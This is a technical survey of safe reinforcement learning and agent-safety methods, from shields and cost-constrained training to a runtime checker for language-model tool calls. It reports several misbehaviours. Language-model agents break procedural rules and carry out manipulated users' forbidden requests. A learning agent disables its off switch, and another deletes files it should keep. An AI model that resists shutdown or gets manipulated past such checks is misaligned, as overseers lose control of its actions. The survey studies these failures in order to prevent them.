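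The winning region $W$ is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To find it, a program starts with all the safe positions and removes any from which the environment can force the agent out of the set in one turn. The environment may then be able to force the agent out of the smaller set from other positions, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. In the cliff example, the first round removes the positions in which even braking takes the car over the edge. The second round removes speed 5 with 5 cells left. The remaining positions are exactly those with $v(v-1)/2 \le d$.

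If $g$ is the current position, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the position that follows action $a$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

In the water tank example, the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The level must stay below 100 litres, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres.

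### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with an agent that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Replacing actions complicates learning, because the agent picks one action and the environment responds to another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring the rejected action. The designer can penalize it, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or give it the reward that the replacement received. With the second method, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because it isn't penalized for choosing them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy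 never chooses unsafe actions.

The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the result closer to the agent's first choice and lets the agent learn about several actions at once.

A learning algorithm can still find the best policy that the shield allows. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. This holds if the agent can see the shield's state as well as the environment's, and if how the shield chooses replacement actions does not change over time.

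### What minimal interference proves

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if the environment could then respond, in ways the abstraction permits, so that a violation follows whatever the agent does afterwards. If every permitted response has some chance of occurring, the blocked action carries a risk that no later action can remove. An environment like this is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

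So the result depends on the abstraction. Suppose the designer of the car's shield allows for ice, which may make the car slide one extra cell in any step in which it moves. Stopping from speed 4 can then take 9 cells instead of 6. With 10 cells left, the shield must block holding speed as well as accelerating, because holding speed could leave the car 5 cells when it needs 9 to stop. If the road is dry, blocking the car from holding speed is a false rejection, but the shield is still minimal in the sense of the proof.

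The disk agent's shield can go wrong in the same way. If its abstraction includes the possibility that another program may erase the tape at any time, the shield will never let the agent delete paper.tex, even right after copying it. A designer who knows the tape is write-protected can add that fact to the abstraction, and the shield will then allow the deletion.

The proof also doesn't account for how likely an accident is, so the shield blocks an action that leads to disaster once in a billion times just as it blocks one that always does. The proof also relies on the assumption that the abstraction includes everything that can happen.

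### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. Computing a shield took at most a few seconds for the four tasks where they give a time:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | do not crash, and do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | do not crash into a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
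| Car on a 480×480-pixel map | do not hit a wall | 2 seconds |
| Water tank | never run dry or overflow, and keep each valve setting for three steps | under 1 second |

The fifth task was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule without changing the agent's score.

In the driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe choices found the best route. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score.

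These results showed that a shield can help an agent learn by reducing the time it wastes on accidents. But the shields had very good information. Both grid shields used exact models of their worlds, and the *Seaquest* shield read oxygen and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

### Moving between safe states

A planner can use a similar idea without solving a game over every position. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, study planning when some events are outside the agent's control. They call a state safe if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach its goal. The agent can therefore wait in a safe state without risking a dead end, but it may still have to cross unsafe states to reach its goal.

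The agent crosses them with a robust plan, whose actions work whatever events occur on the way. For each step, the planner lists the facts that events could have made false by then, and the action at that step may not depend on any of them. Suppose the disk agent is allowed to delete a file only if it is archived or disposable, and another program might erase the tape. Once the agent has archived paper.tex, the planner must allow for the copy on tape being erased, so a robust plan can delete the log and the cache but not the original paper.tex.

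The agent starts with a plan that takes few unsafe actions in a row. It carries out the longest initial sequence of actions that is certain to succeed and to end in a safe state, then observes the world again and revises the plan if necessary. If it finds no robust plan to the next safe state, it waits.

In one test, an underwater vehicle has to cross the path of a ship. At the first crossing, the ship needs 8 steps to get in the way and the vehicle needs 5 to cross, so the vehicle goes ahead. At the second crossing, the ship could arrive in time, so the vehicle stops, looks again and passes behind the ship. In another test, the agent has to walk across platforms that shrink and disappear. Chrpa and colleagues ran each method 100 times on six versions of each problem. The table gives the range of success rates over the six versions.

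| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98% | 1–24% |
| Replan after every event | 47–93% | 0–15% |
| Retreat to a safe state when danger is near | 80–100% | 83–100% |
| Move between safe states | 100% | 100% |

A planner called PRP, which tries to prepare for every possible event in advance, solved only one of the 12 problems within half an hour.

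Chrpa and colleagues designed both test worlds, and safe states in them are close together. Their method fails if the agent has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row, because the last might vanish just as the agent stands on it. A more flexible agent could wait on the first platform, watch the others and step back if necessary, but their agent would wait in its safe state forever. A domain expert also has to tell the planner which states are safe.

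### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A shield checks actions against the current state of the world, which often isn't known exactly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) therefore track the set of all states the world could be in, given the agent's past actions and observations, and call this set the belief support. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every belief support that might follow.

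When the disk agent has only its directory listing, the belief support contains two states, one in which paper.tex has a copy on tape and one in which it does not, so the shield blocks the deletion. After the agent queries the tape and finds a copy, only the first state remains and the shield can allow the deletion.

This is stricter than asking whether each possible state has a safe action. A robot that doesn't know whether a trap is on its left or its right has a safe move in either case, but no single sideways move is safe in both.

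The shield's model does not need probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the model must include every transition that can happen, and it may include some that cannot. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must include every possible transition and no others.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six small grid tasks, including one in which a robot must escape a faster pursuer it can see only at close range. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule. In two of the settings, they switched the shield off partway through training, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The counts below are averages over the six tasks.

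| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agent whose shield faded out learned most of the safe behaviour. Its 5 violations may be acceptable if the shield is stricter than necessary, but not if a single violation would be catastrophic.

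The shield also made success more likely for an agent acting at random. In a maze of traps, the agent crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In the pursuit task, the shield raised a random agent's success rate only from about 1% to 8%, because it prevented capture but did not guide the agent toward the goal.

### When nobody has a model

All of these methods need a description of the environment before the agent starts. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that instead learns a model of the environment from the agent's experience during training and regularly rebuilds the shield from it. The program merges situations that seem to behave alike, so the shield can block an action the agent has never tried if a similar one has led to trouble.

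Early in training the program has little data, so an ordinary version of the learning algorithm would often classify safe actions as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if a long stretch of matching experience supports it, and allow actions on which the program has no data.

Because of this optimism, the shield cannot rule out accidents, and Waga and colleagues claim only that it reduces them. The agent has to experience some accidents before the shield can prevent similar ones. This may be acceptable for a simulated robot that bumps into walls, but a disk agent might have to destroy a manuscript before its shield learned to protect others.

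### Tools for building shields

Few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields, although the theory is well developed. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame this on the lack of convenient software and the difficulty of writing a model. As far as they know, their program, Tempest, is the only one that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Until 2026, its users had to read its output tables into their training programs by hand. The new library, TempestPy, lets them compute and apply a shield from Python in a few lines.

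Tempest's shields can tolerate some risk. Let $p_{\min}(s')$ be the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. With the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the risk of an action is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\min}(s')$$

The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold the user sets. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. With a threshold of zero, the shield allows only actions that leave the agent a sure way to avoid an accident, if any such actions exist.

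A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, but the risk over a whole run can be much higher. Suppose an action causes an accident 5% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state, where it can stop. A threshold of 5% allows this action every time. Over 20 repetitions, the chance of an accident is 64%.

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the library on two grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed few accidents, while the unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, the agent must avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield was based on the assumption that the opponent would make the worst possible moves, and with a threshold of zero the agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught.

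The grid worlds come with a translator that writes the model automatically. For other environments, users have to write the model themselves, along with a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states. Tempest also lists every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the listing with a method that handles many states at once.

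### Agent-C: checking tool calls as a language model writes them

Nobody can list every state of a customer database or a web browser, so most language-model agents cannot use shields of this kind. Some rules for these agents concern only the order and content of tool calls, and a program can check them without a full model of the world. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks such rules while the model is still writing the call.

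A developer writes rules using a few basic forms. For example, Before requires one tool call to come earlier than another, After requires one to follow another, and Forall restricts every use of a tool. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent look up an order only if it has already found the customer's account by email and the order belongs to that account. Rules can also depend on the tools' data. To check that a refund goes to the original payment method, Agent-C looks up how the customer paid.

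Agent-C keeps a log of all the calls so far and, like Soteria's monitor, adds each proposed call to the log before the tool runs. It translates the log and the rules into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether any continuation of the log could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and the model writes another. Agent-C can resume from the start of the rejected call if the model exposes its word probabilities, but commercial models that don't expose them have to be prompted again from the beginning. If the model hasn't written an acceptable call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

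Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and the percentage in which it also completed the task, first without a guard and then with Agent-C.

| Model | Retail: no violation | Retail: completed too | Airline: no violation | Airline: completed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 → 100 | 77 → 80 | 70 → 100 | 42 → 44 |
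| GPT-5 | 92 → 100 | 71 → 74 | 71 → 100 | 38 → 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38 → 100 | 26 → 53 | 35 → 100 | 17 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 100 | 11 → 42 | 35 → 100 | 12 → 39 |

As with Soteria, the perfect scores show only that the monitor works, so the completion rates are more informative. Those of the small Qwen models rose a lot, which suggests that having to follow the procedure helped them do the job. The stronger models improved much less. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline tasks, yet preventing all these violations raised its completion rate by less than two percentage points. Qwen3-32B did slightly better on the airline tasks with AgentSpec, completing 39%, but it broke a rule in about a fifth of the tasks.

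The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the retail tasks and fully carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, no model completed a harmful request. These commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist such users better without a guard.

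With Qwen3-32B, the checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, going back within a call instead of prompting again raised the completion rate from 37% to 42% and cut the text that the model wrote by 40%. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the shop's written policy, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with these as with the handwritten rules. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one model.

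Agent-C's guarantee is weaker than a shield's. A shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does next. Agent-C checks only whether some sequence of later calls would satisfy the rules as written. If a rule required the agent to restore a file from tape after deleting it, Agent-C would let the agent delete paper.tex even when the tape is empty, because a call to the restore tool could still follow in the log. It would likewise let the car accelerate at speed 4 with 10 cells left under a rule that the car must brake after accelerating. Agent-C marks the run as an error if the agent tries to finish without doing what a rule requires, but in the tape example the file has already been lost.

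Rules about the past are more reliable. A developer can protect the manuscript by requiring a look-up to confirm that a copy is on tape before any deletion. This still assumes, as Kamath and colleagues state, that no other process changes the tools' data. If the nightly job erases the tape between the look-up and the deletion, the agent still destroys the only copy.

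## Changing the goal or the reward instead

Shields, plan filters and outcome constraints leave the agent's objective unchanged. They may stop the disk agent from deleting paper.tex, but the deletion is still the shortest route to its goal, so the agent will delete the file as soon as a check fails to cover that action. The alternative is to include the harm in the objective. An agent whose objective penalizes losing the manuscript has a reason to avoid every action that would lose it, including actions that no rule mentions. When every option does some damage, the agent can pick the least damaging one, whereas prohibitions can only stop it from acting.

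In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) write that constraints protect only what a designer thinks to specify, and they do not assume that a designer can specify everything relevant. They also point out that much work on safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent accidents while the agent learns. If the reward is wrong, such an agent can avoid accidents during learning and still learn a harmful policy.

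### A price on each lost file

The simplest change to a planner's objective adds a penalty to the cost of a plan. For the disk agent,

$$\text{cost} = \text{steps} + w \times (\text{irreplaceable files lost})$$

Deleting paper.tex then has a cost of $1 + w$, and deleting the log and the cache has a cost of 2, so the planner picks a harmless plan whenever $w$ is greater than 1.

A weight that works on one disk can fail on another. Suppose a second disk is too full but has no old.log or cache, and archiving takes 20 steps because the tape is slow. The only harmless plan is to archive the manuscript and then delete it, which takes 21 steps, so $w$ must exceed 20. A designer who chose $w = 5$ and tested it on the original disk would not notice the problem until the agent ran on the second.

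A very large $w$ is the obvious remedy, but it can make the agent too cautious when it is uncertain. If there is a probability $p$ that the manuscript has no copy on tape, deleting it takes one step and carries an expected penalty of $pw$, for a total of $1 + pw$. With $w = 1{,}000$, the agent prefers this to deleting the log and the cache only if $p$ is below one in a thousand. A strict shield would block the deletion at any $p$ above zero, whereas the penalty lets the agent accept small risks. With $w = 1{,}000{,}000$, the agent would take up to 1,000 extra steps to remove a risk of one in a thousand, which a user waiting for disk space might find excessive.

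No weight can prevent harm if every plan that reaches the goal causes it. When the tape is offline and there is nothing else to delete, the optimal plan that reaches the goal destroys the manuscript, whatever $w$ is. The designer has to let the agent give up and set a penalty $g$ for doing so. The agent then deletes the manuscript when $1 + w < g$. With an outcome constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose $g$, because the planner rejects the goal.

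*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the general form as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures the agent's impact and $\mu$ is the weight. It recommends putting an upper bound on $u$, so that a still larger success cannot offset a large impact. The disk agent's reward has an upper bound of 1, so any penalty above 1 makes destroying the manuscript worse than doing nothing, however slow the harmless route is.

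### Limits on the average amount of harm

A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to put a price on it. A constrained Markov decision process allows this by adding a cost function and a limit to the usual states, actions and rewards. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

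$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected discounted cost, and $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve this problem turns the limit back into a penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[\, J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \,\big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ does the same job as $w$, but the training program sets it. After each round of learning, the program updates it by

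$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the policy exceeds the limit, the penalty grows, and if the policy stays below the limit, the penalty shrinks. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains that the agent usually learns two separate estimates for this purpose, one of future reward and one of future cost.

The limit applies to an average, so it permits some violations unless it is set to zero. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and always causes an accident, a safe route earns 5 and never causes one, and the limit is 0.01 accidents per run. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ earns $10p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 5p$ on average and causes $p$ accidents per run. The best policy within the limit sets $p$ to 0.01 and earns 5.05 on average. It causes an accident in one run out of a hundred to earn 1% more than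 the safe route.

The same example shows why training can be unstable. The agent always takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 5, because the shortcut is then worth more than the safe route, and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 5. Suppose the agent adapts fully after every update and $\eta$ is 1. A round with the shortcut raises $\lambda$ by 0.99, and each safe round lowers it by 0.01, so one round of accidents follows every 99 safe ones. The average meets the limit, but none of the individual policies is the right one. Practical algorithms adapt more gradually but still oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to damp the oscillations.

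Averages can also hide very bad runs. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports safety costs during training for a simulated car that drives to a goal. With TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that uses a multiplier, the average cost was about 17, but the worst tenth of runs reached 51 or more. A method that focuses on bad outcomes had an average of 1 and a cost of zero in most runs, but its 99th percentile was still 39. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observed state, had an average of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero. Its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

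An agent that can observe its remaining budget can adjust its behavior during a run, before the budget runs out. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a later variant for softer limits. It penalizes the agent only when it exceeds the budget, and then for all the cost so far in a single step. The reward therefore changes abruptly at that point, and the agent's value estimates have to fit the change.

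### Penalties, cost limits and hard constraints compared

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for any requirement that is not negotiable. Part of their case is mathematical. There may be no weight at all that produces the solution the designer wants, as a small planning example shows. Suppose the user would accept losing one old draft but no more, and the disk agent has three plans:

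| Plan | Steps | Drafts lost | Cost with penalty $w$ per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | $1 + 3w$ |
| B | 10 | 1 | $10 + w$ |
| C | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A rule that allows at most one lost draft selects plan B. No value of $w$ makes the penalty select it, because B beats C only when $w$ is below 2 and beats A only when $w$ is above 4.5. As $w$ rises, the planner switches directly from A to C. Letting the agent choose between plans at random removes the problem, and Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that multipliers can in principle solve constrained decision processes exactly. But few users would want a random choice between losing three drafts and losing none.

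Limits are also more practical to set than weights because they are in units that people understand. A weight means nothing by itself, so designers find it by trial and error. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a method with a multiplier can meet the requirement in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights hit the target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. Those reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues add that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

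They also argue that raising a limit from zero to three accidents is a visible decision that somebody has to defend, while lowering a penalty's weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This seems right, and it applies to planning agents as much as to the classifiers in their experiments. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

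Experiments with simulated robots show that a multiplier does not reliably enforce the limit. Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tests in which robots must avoid hazards or stay below a set speed. They compared the best fixed weight for each limit with two ways of updating the multiplier: the update rule above and PID control, which also responds directly to the current size of the excess. For two of the tasks, each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost.

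| Task and limit | Best fixed weight | Simple update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, limit 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle, limit 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |

Neither update rule was consistently better. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, PID control more than tripled the return of the simple rule, but only by exceeding the limit almost threefold. Across the four navigation tasks, 11 of the 24 average costs were over the limit, some of them only slightly. The amount of return given up for safety also varied greatly. With the simple rule, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 left the return on the Circle task about the same but cut the return on the Goal task by more than two thirds.

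Fixed weights transfer just as badly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest weight that kept an agent's return above 75% of its unpenalised level, and found 1 for one task, 10 for two others and 30 for another two. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, cites this sensitivity as a reason to use a multiplier, and notes that a fixed penalty can still favour a high-reward run that breaks the safety budget.

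Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any cost limit above zero when a single violation would be catastrophic. They require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. This requirement causes a problem for methods that use a multiplier. Because costs are never negative, the multiplier can only rise when the limit is zero, so an early overestimate makes the agent permanently too cautious.

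Other methods cut the safety cost as fast as possible whenever the policy is unsafe, which can stop the agent from learning a safe way to reach the reward. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a corridor where one action is dangerous and another is safe. Early in training, the agent still sometimes picks the dangerous action, so the fastest way to reduce accidents may be to stay out of the corridor, and the agent then never learns to walk through it safely. Wagner and colleagues therefore require each update to achieve only part of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in their tests) and use the remaining freedom to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost, where that is possible, and to the best reward available at that cost.

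They compared their method with ten others on seven tasks, with every cost limit set to zero. These are some of the results for a simulated car that must reach a goal among many hazards:

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 6.1 |
| FOCOPS | 27% | 6.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 2.6 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.3 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.9 |
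| C-TRPO | 89% | −2.1 |

The safest methods scored below zero, which means they hardly did the task. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise, but its agent still breaks the safety rule in a third of its episodes, far too often for the rule to count as a hard constraint. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the other methods from 0 to 15, safety fell on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly but safety clearly fell.

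A hard override works better than a penalty where one can be built. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tests both on an agent that controls a simulated machine and chooses how long to wait before its next correction. One version had a program that overrides unsafe choices, and the other had a penalty with a multiplier, based on the same safety test. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalised agent's rate of hard violations was 35% at its best checkpoint and 59% at the end of training. The agent with the override had none, because the override prevents them by design. That agent was also more useful, because it could wait longer between corrections without hedging against a penalty.

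### Harm to other agents' goals

All these methods assume that somebody has decided what to penalize. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) derives the penalty from what other agents want to do. A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves another agent unable to reach a goal that the agent could have reached before. The plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score.

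In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither animal can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal.

A compiler turns this into an ordinary planning problem with action costs. The agent first reaches its own goal, and the planner saves a copy of the resulting state. For each listed goal, the planner then looks for a plan that the relevant agent could use to achieve it from that state. If it finds one, it marks the goal as achieved at zero cost. Otherwise, it must take a special action whose cost is the goal's weight. It restores the saved state after each attempt. The lowest-cost plan therefore begins with actions that minimize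 the total weight of the goals left unachievable. Because the agent's real actions have zero cost, the planner will take a detour of any length to keep another agent's goal achievable.

For the disk agent, the designer could list the user's goal of printing paper.tex with weight $w$. Deleting the only copy makes this goal unreachable, so the planner incurs a penalty of $w$, as it would if the designer had penalized losing the file. If the user can restore files from tape, the goal stays reachable when the agent archives the manuscript before deleting it. This may still spoil the user's plan to open the file on the disk. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect and have a separate compiler for it.

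They also tried the simpler idea of changing as few facts as possible, which needs no list of goals. In the disk example, deleting the manuscript, paper.tex, changes one fact about the files, while deleting the log and the cache changes two, so a planner that minimises change deletes the manuscript. Something similar happened in one of their 12 test problems, shown in the second row below.

| Problem | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Goals blocked: fewest changes | Goals blocked: side-effect planning | Planning time, ordinary and side-effect |
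|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s, 38 s |
| Floor tiles (a) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s, 56 s |
| Floor tiles (c) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s, 97 s |
| Storage (c) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s, 16 s |

Side-effect planning blocked no goals in any problem except the wildlife one. But ordinary planning also blocked none in seven of the 12 problems, and two of the other five were copies of the storage problem with irrelevant objects added. The experiment therefore demonstrates that the method works, as Klassen and colleagues say, but gives little idea of how often it would help. The extra objects also slowed compilation, from about 1 second to 49 when there were three times as many.

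The method assumes that other agents wait until the plan is finished, and it considers only what they can do immediately afterward. It also protects only the listed goals, and Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent preserving them might cause more disruption to unlisted goals.

### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that people write a reward with particular situations in mind. The agent should therefore treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and remain uncertain about what the designer wanted in others.

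Suppose the disk agent's designer tested it only on disks full of logs and caches. On those disks, a reward that ignores manuscripts and a reward that heavily penalises losing them would have led to the same behaviour. The designer had no chance to notice the difference, so the stated reward gives no evidence about which one the designer intended.

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a reward by a list of weights on features of a route, such as its length or the amount of grass it crosses. Let $w^*$ be the intended weights, $\tilde w$ the stated ones and $\tilde M$ the environment that the designer had in mind. They assume that

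$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of route $\xi$, and the average is over the routes that an agent following $\tilde w$ would take in $\tilde M$. In other words, designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them, and a larger $\beta$ means that they are better at it. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have stated, so they use approximations.

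An agent that is uncertain about the penalty for losing the manuscript may still delete it. Suppose it considers three penalties equally likely: 10, 0 and −10, where −10 means that the user wants the manuscript gone. The average is 0, so an agent that minimises expected cost deletes the manuscript in one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. Deleting the manuscript then has a cost of 11, one for the step plus the penalty of 10, so the agent deletes the log and the cache instead, at a cost of 2.

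The experiments used grid maps. The designer's map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test map also had lava, which the stated reward did not cover. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while an agent that was uncertain about the reward mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the agent had no lava sensor, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The uncertain agent still avoided lava when the designer had based the reward on the raw readings. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

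An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use as an example. They expect the agent will have to ask the designer about new situations. The method also fails if the set of rewards it considers contains nothing close to the intended one. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan looks worst. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists several ways to handle this, including comparison with a fixed set of baseline features.

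### Penalties on impact of any kind

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, requires even less knowledge of what the designer wants. The agent receives a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

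$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

where $\text{SCALE}(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$.

Suppose the disk agent has two auxiliary rewards, one for printing paper.tex and one for using the cached data, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the only copy of the manuscript reduces the first to 0, for a scaled penalty of 10/20, or 0.5. Deleting the cache reduces the second to 9, because a program can rebuild it, for a penalty of 0.05. Deleting the log affects neither. With a reward of 1 for getting below 90% and a discount factor of 0.9, deleting the manuscript is worth $1 - 0.5\lambda$, and deleting the log and then the cache is worth $0.9\,(1 - 0.05\lambda)$. Nobody told the agent that manuscripts matter, but it keeps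 the manuscript if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.22.

The reasoning is that an action that ruins many unrelated aims probably ruins the intended one too. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every aim that involves vases. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where the agent could never retrieve it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis on the same method, reports that it also works in more complex environments.

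If the penalty measures how far the world differs from how it would look had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own successes. It might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable its off switch without penalty, since by staying on it could earn more of every auxiliary reward.

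The version that learns without a model of the world disabled the switch anyway. The switch-off was still two steps away, so a comparison over a single step barely showed the difference. Turner and colleagues propose comparing predictions several steps ahead, which requires a model. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which presents a rival method, notes that penalising gains may also discourage the agent from making changes people want.

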